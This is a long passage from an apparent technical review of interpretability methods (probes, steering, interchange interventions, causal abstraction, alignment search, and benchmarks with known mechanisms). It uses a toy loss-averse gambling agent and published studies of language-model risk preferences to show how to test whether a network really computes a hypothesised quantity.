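Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found the opposite. They studied the *realisation effect*, in which people tend to take more risk while a loss is still on paper, such as on an unsold share, and less once the loss is final. They asked whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, represents the distinction between paper and final losses and uses it.

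They wrote matched pairs of prompts, one presenting an outcome as still open and the other as closed, in settings such as casinos, investments and expense claims. From 756 pairs they computed a mean-difference direction at layer 18. On another 756 pairs, the closed version had the higher projection onto this direction 91% of the time, compared with 81% for 324 pairs that also asked the model for a wager or an investment choice. The model's activations therefore clearly encode whether an outcome is presented as open or closed.

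The strength of the signal did not predict the model's wagers, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Across all prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 francs larger, but this difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant after Walsh and Barkett controlled for differences such as the setting and the amount at stake. Within matched pairs, the change in projection had a correlation of 0.072 with the change in wager and 0.001 with the change in the model's chosen risk level on a five-point scale.

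Steering did not reliably move the wagers either. Pushing towards "closed" raised the average wager by 7 francs at a dose of 50, by 15 at 100 and by 13 at 150. Pushing the other way at a dose of 50 also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every dose.

Walsh and Barkett also ran a positive control, a test in which steering ought to work if it works at all. They asked the model to label each scenario as "realised" or "paper". Without steering, it answered "realised" 14% of the time. This rose to 20% at a dose of 100 and fell to 12% at −100. Both changes were as expected, but the model's accuracy stayed near 52%, barely better than guessing. Some prompts in the control contained the instructions twice, and the steering direction was slightly different from the one in the main experiment.

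This weak control limits what we can conclude from the main result. If steering barely changed the model's judgement of whether a loss was final, it may not have changed the internal distinction enough to test whether wagers depend on that distinction.

### Why the results differ

Zhu and colleagues fitted their direction to what the model preferred, while Walsh and Barkett fitted theirs to a fact about the prompt. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains simply why this difference matters. Suppose a preference grows stronger along some direction ω in the activations. A push Δh then changes the log-odds of the preferred answer through ω · Δh, the part of the push that lies along ω. A push at right angles to ω doesn't change those log-odds, even if its direction carries a lot of information.

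The weighing network shows how this can happen. It scores both the coin gamble and an offer to win $320 or lose $200 at −2. Its internal values are (60, 100) for the first and (160, 200) for the second, so the direction between them is (100, 100). A tester can use that direction to tell these large stakes from small ones perfectly, but adding it raises both internal values equally, so the score stays at −2. Walsh and Barkett favour an explanation of this kind, in which the model represents whether the loss is final but sets its wagers mainly by habits and familiar numbers.

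A direction fitted to predict choices will tend to move choices. Close to the output, every rival mechanism has been reduced to a score for accepting, so adding 2.5 logits to a score of −2 gives 62% acceptance whether a loss weight, a default bias or a pessimistic belief produced the −2. This is a particular concern for the vectors Zhu and colleagues built, which worked best at layer 39, near the model's output. Their two preference vectors, which measured the same preference in different ways, had a correlation of 0.64 near the output, at layer 41, but −0.63 near the input, at layer 1.

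The experiments also differed in where they steered. Zhu and colleagues tried many layers and changed every token, while Walsh and Barkett changed only the last token at one layer. Later layers may therefore still have been able to draw on the original information from the earlier, unchanged tokens. The best layer for reading a quantity may also not be the best layer for steering it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered a model's choices between tasks. Its probe generalized best to new cases at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at layer 23.

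The dose may also have been too small. On the prompts that asked for wagers, the open and closed versions differed by an average of 137 along the direction. If the steering doses are in the same units, a dose of 50 is just over a third of that difference. Walsh and Barkett reject this explanation because even a weak push in the opposite direction should have lowered the wagers. But if the effect of the push was smaller than the noise, the average could have moved either way.

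Finally, Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of each answer, which can show a shift from 40% to 45%, while Walsh and Barkett recorded the number the model wrote. A model that usually writes "100" may keep writing it after its probabilities have changed, which would produce a median change of zero.

### Refitting the preferences after steering

Two studies also estimated preference parameters again after steering. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, did this for patience. A model played an unemployed worker who received a benefit and a new wage offer each day. If it accepted an offer, it kept that wage permanently. A more patient worker waits for a higher wage, so the lowest wage the model would accept implies a *discount factor*, the value it puts on a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today.

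Cook and colleagues built one steering vector from prompts about risk tolerance and another from prompts about patience. The risk vector moved the estimated discount factor of Phi 4, a Microsoft model, across a wide range, up to about 0.85. The discount factor of Gemma 3 27B did not change at any steering strength. Neither vector worked clearly better than the other, so the experiment could not show whether the models treated waiting as a question of patience or of risk.

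The game makes impatience hard to separate from overestimating the risk of death. The worker had a stated chance of dying each day, and an agent that overestimates this chance accepts low wages just as an impatient one does. The discount factors estimated without steering were also noisy. For almost every combination of model and wording, their standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 across versions of the game with different benefits, wages and risks, so a small shift after steering could easily go unnoticed.

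Their steering worked better in a simpler game, in which the model decides how much of a pot of money to give another player. They built the vector from prompts about currency trading that told the model to be either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable". It still changed offers in the ordinary version of the game, moving them towards nothing when applied in one direction and towards an equal split when applied in the other. They reported the changes in offers but did not refit the models' aversion to inequality.

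*Sparks of Rationality* refitted loss aversion itself. It trained a probe to recognise fear in text and added the resulting direction to a model's activations while the model considered even-chance gambles. The gains and losses ranged from $5 to $14. A logistic regression then gave the line on which the model accepts half the time:

G = λL + entry fee

A default bias makes the agent require a fixed extra gain, however small the loss. For the coin agent, a bias of 2.5 logits adds $100 to the gain it needs. If the possible loss is L dollars, an agent with that bias and no extra weight on losses needs a gain of L + 100, while an agent with a loss weight of λ = 2 and no bias needs 2L. Both need $200 when the loss is $100.

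Without steering, Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion. Under fear steering, it began to require a fixed extra gain before accepting a gamble, whatever the possible loss. A default bias would produce this change, which raises the intercept of the line relating required gain to possible loss. A larger loss weight would instead make the line steeper, although *Sparks of Rationality* describes the result as consistent with greater sensitivity to losses. In other reasoning models, fear steering raised the slope, the intercept or both. The estimate of the intercept is also less reliable than that of the line as a whole, because the data start at a loss of $5 and the line has to be extended to zero.

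The fear direction also changed other parameters in ways that made Qwen3-4B more cautious. In gambles with only gains, the model valued each further dollar less and gave too little weight to small and moderate chances of winning.

Prompting the model to act afraid was even cruder, because the model then rejected every gamble. λ can't be estimated from such answers, so the study drew a substitute line 5% above the largest gain-to-loss ratio the model had rejected. With every gamble rejected, that ratio is 14/5, so the line falls at 2.94 whatever the model's loss weight.

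### Checks on a steering result

Suppose a tester finds a direction that appears to represent the cautious agent's loss weight, and steering along it makes the agent accept the coin gamble more often. Several things other than a change in the loss weight could have caused the increase.

Opposite pushes should have opposite effects. Lowering λ from 2 to 1 raises acceptance from 12% to 62%, and raising it from 2 to 2.5 lowers acceptance to 4%. If both pushes raise acceptance, the tester has probably damaged the network, because an agent that answers at random accepts half the time. The two effects can differ in size. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, subtracting the vector from one of two harmless tasks could completely control the choice, while adding it gave only a small boost.

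The effect should also grow with the dose. As λ falls from 2 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, acceptance of the coin gamble rises from 12% to 32%, 62% and 85%. Fan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features people can interpret, to strengthen two risk-related features inside Llama-3.3-70B, and found a graded response. Without steering, the agent began to gamble once the prize reached about 125 tokens. A moderate dose lowered this to about 75, and a stronger one to between 65 and 70. Prompting was much less predictable. Telling the agent to be "barely" risk-taking had no effect, while "slightly" made it gamble for a prize of 20 to 25 tokens.

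Strong enough steering will disrupt the model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, choices became less consistent as steering grew stronger. In one printed example, Qwen3-8B under a strong fear vector loses track of a simple question about money and repeats its instructions before it picks an answer. Stating the steering strength as a fraction of the activations' typical length, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* does, makes it easier to see when the strength is extreme. An interchange intervention doesn't require choosing a strength, because it inserts a value that the network computed for a real input.

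Steering with random directions of the same length should have no effect. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tested a random direction and found none. Zhu and colleagues compared their main vector only with their two other vectors, which shows that it works better than a list of words but not how much effect any large change would have. A tester who searches many layers for the best result should run the same search with random directions, since the best of forty attempts will look good by luck.

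Steering should change only the behaviour that the formula ties to the modelled quantity. A change in the loss weight should not affect the agent's arithmetic, its estimate of the odds or its choices between sure gains. If steering makes the agent say that tails is less likely, the tester has changed a belief. The vectors in Zhu and colleagues' study also changed how risky the model rated 150 everyday activities, and could make it describe stealing a cable connection as a fairly minor offence. Zhu and colleagues present this as successful transfer, but it also suggests that the vectors carry something much broader than a loss weight.

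The agent should also still answer in the required form. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, at a dose of −50, 106 of 216 answers to one group of prompts did not follow the instruction to give exactly two whole numbers.

As a last check, the tester offers the steered agent many combinations of gain and loss and refits the formula to estimate λ and the default bias again. If steering changed only the loss weight, λ should change and the default bias should stay at zero. The table shows how often the coin agent would accept each offer, or choose the gamble over the sure amount, after each of three changes.

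| What steering changed | Win $120 or lose $100 | Win $12 or lose $10 | Win $1,200 or lose $1,000 | $100 or nothing, against a sure $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 45% | under 1% | 62% |
| Loss weight, from 2 to 1 | 62% | 51% | 99% | 62% |
| Default bias, by 2.5 logits towards accepting | 62% | 91% | under 1% | 95% |
| Answers became random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The three changes look much the same on the coin gamble alone, but the other offers distinguish them. A tester who steers the network and then repeats only the original gamble has therefore not tested the loss weight.

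A refitted λ is interpretable only if the formula still describes the agent. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* recommends checking this before interpreting any parameter. It fitted a wide range of utility functions to six unsteered models, and the best function for each model predicted 60% to 94% of new choices. If the formula predicts the steered agent's choices much worse than it predicted the original agent's, the change in λ may reflect only the poor fit.

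## Test the whole decision computation by exchanging internal values

Steering can show that a direction in the activations affects the agent's choices, but the loss-weight formula describes a series of steps from the offer to the choice. A tester can check those steps with interchange interventions, running the agent on two offers, copying an internal value from one run into the other, and letting the network finish. If the network works as the formula describes, the formula will predict the resulting choice.

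### Write the formula as a causal graph

A *causal graph* lists the quantities in a computation and shows which ones directly determine which others. With G for the gain, L for the loss and q for the chance of losing, the loss-weight formula becomes:

weighted gain = (1 − q) × G

weighted loss = λ × q × L

net value = weighted gain − weighted loss

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05 × net value))

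Each quantity is a *node* in the graph. The graph also predicts what happens when a tester overrides a node. For example, fixing the weighted loss at 40 changes the net value and the choice, but not the weighted gain.

Each rival mechanism needs its own graph. The default-bias graph uses the unweighted loss, q × L, and subtracts 2.5 logits at the last step. The pessimistic graph adds a node for the inflated chance of losing, which affects both the weighted gain and the weighted loss.

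The tester then maps each node to a place in the network, such as a direction in the activations at one layer, at the last token of the offer. Probes can suggest places to try. The network must also compute the weighted loss before the net value.

### Copy one value and predict the choice

Suppose the tester runs the agent on an even chance of winning $120 or losing $40, records its internal loss value, and writes that value over the one in the coin gamble. The three mechanisms predict:

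Loss weight: 60 − 40 = +20, so 73% acceptance

Default bias: 0.05 × (60 − 20) − 2.5 = −0.5 logits, so 38% acceptance

Pessimistic belief: 40 − 26.7 = +13.3, so 73% acceptance at its sensitivity of 0.075

The loss-weighting agent switches from declining to accepting, while the agent with a default bias still usually declines.

This donor offer differs from the coin gamble only in its loss, so a tester who accidentally copied the whole offer would get the same result as one who copied only the loss. An even chance of winning $20 or losing $40 is a better donor, because the loss-weighting agent accepts it only 18% of the time. Copying just its loss into the coin gamble should still give 73% acceptance, but copying its net value would give 18%.

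The pessimistic agent also switches to accepting, so the tester cannot distinguish it from the loss-weighting agent by exchanging gains or losses between even-chance gambles. The tester has to test the internal probability separately, for example by copying the chance of the bad outcome from the coin gamble into a choice between a 90% chance of $100 and a sure $40. The copied chance is 50% for the loss-weighting agent, which then takes the gamble 62% of the time, and 67% for the pessimistic agent, which takes it 38% of the time.

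The table gives the predicted acceptance rates, assuming that the agent treats taking the sure $40 as declining.

| Internal value copied | Receiving offer | Loss weight | Default bias | Pessimistic belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Coin gamble | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Loss value, from an even chance of winning $20 or losing $40 | Coin gamble | 73% | 38% | 73% |
| Loss value, from a one-in-four chance of losing $100 | Coin gamble | 62% | 32% | 50% |
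| Chance of the bad outcome, from the coin gamble | 90% chance of $100, against a sure $40 | 62% | 12% | 38% |

The third row also distinguishes the weighted loss from the stated loss, because if the tester has found only the stated loss, copying it leaves acceptance at 12%.

### Score the match

A causal graph is a *causal abstraction* of a network if every exchange of values inside the network leads to the choice that the graph predicts for the same exchange at the corresponding node. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory, which allows for degrees of faithfulness and describes steering, sparse autoencoders and many other methods in the same terms.

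Real networks rarely match a simple graph perfectly, so researchers report *interchange accuracy*:

interchange accuracy = exchanges where the network and the graph give the same answer / all exchanges

The score depends on which exchanges the tester includes. If most of them leave the predicted choice unchanged, a map that does nothing will score well. The tester should therefore include many exchanges that are predicted to change the choice, and report a random map's score on the same set.

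Comparing only final answers can also hide a second source of caution. In the agent described earlier with a loss weight of 1.5 and a default bias of 1.25 logits, each source accounts for half of the caution. With the $40 loss copied in, that agent accepts 56% of the time, while the loss-weight graph predicts 73%. The exchange still counts as a match because "accept" is the more likely answer in both cases. Comparing the probabilities reveals the difference. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a measure that compares the full output probabilities of the network and the graph.

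### Search for values that are spread across the network

A network may spread one quantity over many activations. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such quantities by learning a rotation of the activations. After the rotation, a few coordinates should hold the node's value. The method swaps those coordinates between two runs, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs agree with the graph as often as possible.

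The spread network from the toy case holds G − L and G + L, which are 20 and 220 for the coin gamble, and 80 and 160 for the offer to win $120 or lose $40. Copying only G − L from the second offer into the coin gamble gives 56% acceptance, and copying only G + L gives 22%. Neither matches the 73% that loss weighting predicts. But if the tester rotates the two values by 45 degrees, one coordinate depends only on the gain and the other only on the loss. Copying the loss coordinate gives exactly 73%, and the same method works for every even-chance gamble.

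So the spread network matches the loss-weight graph perfectly if the tester allows maps that use rotations, but not if the maps can use only single activations. The match is still useful to a developer because halving the loss coordinate raises acceptance of the coin gamble to 62%, just as lowering λ from 2 to 1 would. But it does not establish that a loss weight is the only correct description of the network.

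### How Alpaca judged prices

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was early to use this method on a large language model, the now very old Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two stated amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues wrote four causal graphs for the task. All four always give the correct answer, so we cannot distinguish them by their answers alone. The table shows the best interchange accuracy for each graph and the approximate score with a random rotation.

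| Value the graph computes on the way | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| Both limits, held as a single value | 72% | 60% |

The results favour the two graphs that check the price against a limit. These two are compatible because the graph with only the lower limit does not specify how the network handles the upper limit. The other two graphs score only 10 to 12 points above a random rotation, and Wu and colleagues reject them as inaccurate.

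The map also worked beyond the prompts used to find it. One map that Wu and colleagues trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94% with those limits and 95% with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. In other tests, the graph that checks both limits scored 83% both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

They also scored this graph on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, and it still reached 71%. They suggest Alpaca was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer. A tester studying caution needs a similar check, because a mechanism should account for the agent's unusual choices as well as its typical ones.

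### What scores to expect

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain networks, includes interchange tests on several tasks. One tests whether a model carries the one when it adds. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, unlike 30 + 47. If the tester copies the model's internal value for the carry from 30 + 47 into its computation of 17 + 25, a model that adds this way should answer 32 instead of 42.

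*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for this benchmark. On multiple-choice questions, alignment search found the value that determines the answer in Llama-3.1 8B, with 100% interchange accuracy at the best layer. For the carry in addition problems, it reached only 65% in the same model and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. Weighing a gamble also involves arithmetic, so a tester should not expect a perfect score even if the agent weighs losses more heavily.

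A low score might also mean that the agent does the sum in another way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about things that repeat in a cycle, such as months, although a calculation that wraps around would seem more natural. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which is closer to the coin gamble, used alignment search to test how models decide which of two quantities is larger. It found that separate signals for the difference in number and the difference in unit affect the answer. An agent might similarly compare a gain with a loss by adding up rough cues, without computing a weighted loss.

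Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search does not prove that a mechanism is absent. The search can miss values that the network stores in a complicated form, and the tester can only test graphs someone has thought of.

### Caution from a default that other signals suppress

In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, sometimes declines to answer factual questions. They broke its activations into interpretable features, followed how the features affected each other, and traced this kind of caution to something that resembles a default bias.

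They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default. When the model recognises a name, "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features on a question about an unknown person, the model made up an answer, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. Suppressing the same features on a familiar name eventually made the model decline to answer.

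An outside observer could describe these refusals with a loss-weight model, in which a wrong answer loses more than a right answer gains. That model might predict many of the refusals, but the experiments point to a default of refusing and a signal that cancels it. The two accounts predict different mistakes. If the AI recognises a name but does not know the requested fact, the familiar name can cancel the default, and the AI answers wrongly. The team suggested this explanation for a false answer about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An AI that weighed the loss from a wrong answer should have been most careful in that case, provided it could tell that it did not know the fact.

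*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found similar directions for known and unknown names in an open model. Steering along them could make the model refuse questions about known names or invent facts about unknown ones. The directions came from the base model but also controlled refusal in the chat version, so chat training apparently reused an existing mechanism.

Both experiments show that a default bias can be a real mechanism inside a language model, but they turned features up or down instead of exchanging values between runs, and neither involved gambles. For the cautious agent, a tester could look for a signal that cancels the default, such as a cue that the user has approved the offer. Copying that signal into the coin gamble should add at most 2.5 logits regardless of the stakes, while removing a loss weight would add more logits for a larger gamble.

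### A flexible map can fit almost any graph

Alignment search looks for a map that makes the network agree with the graph, so a good score may reflect the map more than the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it if the map can take any form.

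The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that some setting of its activations can produce any output. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the whole offer from the activations, compute the graph's prediction, and set the activations to produce that choice. If a loss weight and a default bias predict the same choices on every tested offer, such maps could make both appear to be present in the same agent.

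Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can produce these maps. In their task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must complete the sentence with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks the order of the names. With a flexible, non-linear map, it perfectly matched untrained Pythia models, whose weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map matched it almost perfectly at every stage.

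One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's ability did, which suggests it was measuring something in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained language model that needed a non-linear map, although small networks trained on simple tasks do contain such variables.

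Allowing only linear maps can lower the score. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear maps raised the best score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 64% to 79%, but they warn that more checks are needed to show that the extra accuracy comes from the network. Linear maps can also learn too much. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, and the rotation for Alpaca had 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

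Testing the map on new kinds of input is a stronger safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's score fell sharply. Wu and colleagues got a similar result with their method on a large network with random weights. The method scored up to 69% on the original prompts, about the same as always predicting the most common answer, and 0% on all the tests with changed prompts.

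For the cautious agent, a tester might train the map on losses up to $200, then test it on losses above $500, in another currency and with different wording. Testing on a random tenth of the offers would be too easy, because the map could have learned patterns they share with the training offers. The tester should also run the same search with an untrained network and with graphs for the rival mechanisms. If a default-bias graph scores as well as the loss-weight graph on exchanges where they predict different choices, the map is too flexible.

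### One network can have many explanations

Simple maps do not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

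The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They first found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that perfectly reproduce its behaviour on their own. Each could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average. They then looked for maps from two candidate algorithms to parts of the network that might carry them out, and found 159 with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

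The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of matching maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the improvement levelled off at about four functions.

These networks are far smaller than a language model, but a similar problem occurs in larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, vary little across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. A circuit that a tester finds for declining gambles could therefore be a general-purpose part of the network, or it could explain the agent's decisions on only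 a few offers.

One practical response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept more than one explanation if each predicts the agent's behaviour and lets a developer control it. This is enough for adjusting the agent's caution, but not when the explanations make different predictions about an untested offer.

Many explanations were equally simple in their experiments, so choosing the simplest did not settle the matter. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* builds this requirement into its score by also intervening on the parts the explanation treats as irrelevant.

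In the coin gamble, the tester would keep the activations that represent the gain, the loss and the odds, and replace the others with activations from a different prompt. If the loss-weight graph is complete, acceptance should stay at 12%. If it rises, something outside the graph was making the agent cautious. This comes close to testing the fifth grade of match, that no other route leads to caution, but only for the prompts the tester tries.

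### A swap can activate an unused pathway

A direction can pass an interchange test even if the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a small example, which also works with the losses in the coin gamble. Suppose one part of the agent's network only passes the loss along. It turns a loss L into three internal values, (L, 0, L), and combines them like this:

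output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = L

The third value equals the loss and affects the output. The first also equals the loss, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Now suppose the tester's search picks the direction halfway between the first and second values. For a $100 loss the values are (100, 0, 100), and for a $40 loss they are (40, 0, 40). Copying the second case into the first along this direction gives:

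(70, −30, 100), so the output is 2 × (−30) + 100 = 40

The output is exactly what the tester hoped for, although the third value has not changed. The swap transferred information about the smaller loss from the unused first value to the second value, which then changed the output. Makelov and colleagues call this result an interpretability illusion.

They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an old model, on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Alignment search found a direction inside one layer that seemed to represent the order of the names. Swapping along it removed 47% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, but swapping all the activations at that place slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the effect fell from 47% to 14%. Swapping along a direction in the model's main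 stream of information, which earlier work had linked to the task, had an effect of 141%, enough to reverse the average preference, and still had an effect of 128% without the unused part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can also reject a correct direction. In the toy network, the third value obviously carries the loss. But part of that direction has no effect on the output, because a change in the third value can cancel a change in the second. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so swapping in the $40 loss would give an output of $88 instead of $40. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their toy network are partly arbitrary, since rotating its internal values can make the misleading direction look like the correct one.

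Wu and colleagues also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they would count as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in log-odds because several parts of a network may contribute to the same behavior, and three parts with effects of this size could together change the answer. Both measures are useful for the cautious agent, since a default bias and a loss weight can both contribute to its decision to decline.

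The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A developer could use either direction in the toy network to control the output, but only the third value explains what the network does without interference. In GPT-2, swapping the whole set of activations provides good evidence that the suspicious direction does not normally carry the order of the names, whether or not "illusion" is the right word.

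A tester can run the same check on the coin gamble, using the donor offer that differs only in its loss. If copying one direction raises acceptance to 73%, copying all the activations at that place should also raise it. If acceptance stays at 12% when all the activations are copied, copying the direction alone has probably activated an otherwise unused pathway. The altered activations should also resemble those that real offers produce. In the toy network, the second value is 0 for every real offer, so a value of −30 would reveal the problem.

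## Measure how often the tests err, using agents with known mechanisms

Probes, steering and exchanged values can all mislead, and the checks described so far catch only some of the errors. To find out how many remain, the tester has to try the whole procedure on agents whose mechanism is already known. A laboratory checks a blood test the same way, on people already known to have or not have the disease.

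The *hit rate* is the share of loss-weighting agents that pass the test for a loss weight, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other agents that pass it.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the tester starts out 30% confident that the cautious agent has a loss weight. If the test has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a pass raises that confidence to:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 77%

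But the 10% may come from agents that are easy to tell apart from a loss-weighting one, such as an agent that accepts the coin gamble 62% of the time. If the real alternatives are close rivals, such as a pessimistic belief, and these pass 40% of the time, the same pass gives:

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 46%

The agent has passed the test but still probably has no loss weight. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without a list of the agents used to measure it. The tester should measure the rate for each rival separately, then weight the rates by how plausible each rival is. If half of the remaining 70% probability belongs to rivals that pass 10% of the time and half to rivals that pass 40% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the agent has a loss weight to 58%.

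A second test with the same 80% and 10% rates would raise the 77% to 96%, but only if the two tests err independently. A pessimistic agent that wrongly passes a steering test on even-chance gambles will probably pass an interchange test on the same gambles too. If both tests pass exactly the same agents, the second adds no evidence. The simplest remedy is to run all the tests on every known agent and count how many rivals pass the full set.

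The tester also needs a fair number of agents. If 2 of 20 rivals pass, the measured false-alarm rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Across that interval, the confidence in the bias-based model that a pass justifies could range from 97% down to 52%.

### Agents to include

Researchers call a model that they have deliberately trained to show some behaviour a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study. For the coin gamble, a useful set would include at least these:

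| Known agent | What it computes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weight | Expected value with losses counted double | Pass |
| Default bias | Expected value, minus 2.5 logits | Fail |
| Pessimistic belief | Expected value with the odds of losing doubled, at a sensitivity of 0.075 instead of 0.05 | Fail |
| Ruin avoidance | Expected value, including $100 of future earnings lost if the agent has to stop | Fail |
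| Mixture | A loss weight of 1.5 and a default bias of 1.25 logits | Loss weight explains half the caution |

All five agents should accept the coin gamble 12% of the time. Otherwise a test might succeed just because one agent is more cautious than another.

The starting model may already be cautious before the tester adds a known mechanism. If it already weighs losses more heavily than gains, adding a default bias produces an agent with both mechanisms. A tester who assumes it has only the bias will wrongly count a correct detection of the loss weighting as a false alarm.

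### A known objective is not a known mechanism

The obvious way to make a loss-weighting agent is to train one on a loss-weighted objective. Velez (2026), in *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, did this with an agent that had to cross a 4-by-8 grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. The agent lost 1 point for each step, 1 for reaching the goal, and 30 for falling off the cliff. On each move, wind had a 10% chance of pushing the agent one row towards the cliff. The upper rows were safer but took more steps to reach.

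A learner trained to maximise expected total reward took a middle path 57% of the time. Velez then replaced the total reward with a prospect-theory score. With this score, the agent took the safest path 58% of the time when λ = 1 and 79% of the time when λ = 2.25.

There are reasons to doubt that the last agent has a loss weight of 2.25 inside it. The safest path was already the most common choice at λ = 1, because the prospect-theory score also inflates the small chance of falling. Every outcome in this grid is also a loss, so if the score measures losses from zero, λ cannot change which path is best. The rise from 58% to 79% would then come from the learning process, perhaps because larger scores outweighed the bonus that Velez's method gives for exploring.

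The third reason is the most important. The network's only input is the square the agent is on. It never receives the size of the cliff penalty, so it cannot multiply that penalty by anything. Training used the loss weight, but the network learned only which way to move from each square.

Mislabelled agents like this one distort the error rates. If a tester labels 20 agents as loss-weighting but only 16 are, a perfect test will appear to have a hit rate of 80%. A tester could also label an agent risk-neutral when it has a loss weight. Chen's agent certainly had none, because its table of estimates could be inspected, but a neural network trained in the same environment might learn a loss weight as a shortcut for handling the danger of ruin.

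### Networks built from known programs

One solution is to write the mechanism first and turn it into a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for transformers, the type of network behind language models. It converts each operation in a short program into a piece of network and assembles the pieces in layers. Each intermediate result gets its own set of activations. One example program computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". The compiled network holds 14 numbers for each symbol, of which 12 encode the input, one marks whether the symbol is an "x", and one holds the running fraction.

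A tester could write the loss-weight formula as one program and the default-bias formula as another, using a short list of possible stakes, and compile each into a network. The tester would know each network's mechanism for certain, but the networks would differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero, and trained networks rarely represent quantities so separately.

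Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to follow known programs while keeping their weights more like those of ordinary networks. During training, they ran interchange interventions and penalised the network when its output differed from the program's prediction. An earlier version of this method let the rest of the network influence the answer, so they also exchanged values outside the planned mechanism and penalised any effect on the output. For the coin gamble, a tester would train the network to accept 73% of the time when it receives the $40 loss value, and to keep accepting 12% of the time when anything irrelevant changes.

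Training continued until the 16 main networks scored 100% on interchange tests, so an interchange test at the right location is bound to pass them. The networks are more useful for measuring whether a search finds the right location, and whether a wrong causal graph also passes. Gupta and colleagues also checked the networks by setting parts of them to zero, and found that parts outside the planned mechanism then did affect the output. They note that this may mean the known mechanisms are "not entirely true", although researchers widely consider setting values to zero unreliable.

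Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five methods that search for the connections a network uses. A method that intervenes on the connections did best, and one of the gradient-based methods, which estimate how much the output would respond to small internal changes, did statistically as well. Two years later, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted the errors of three methods on the same benchmark. On average, the method with the fewest false connections added 0.44 per network and missed 1.90 real ones. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors.

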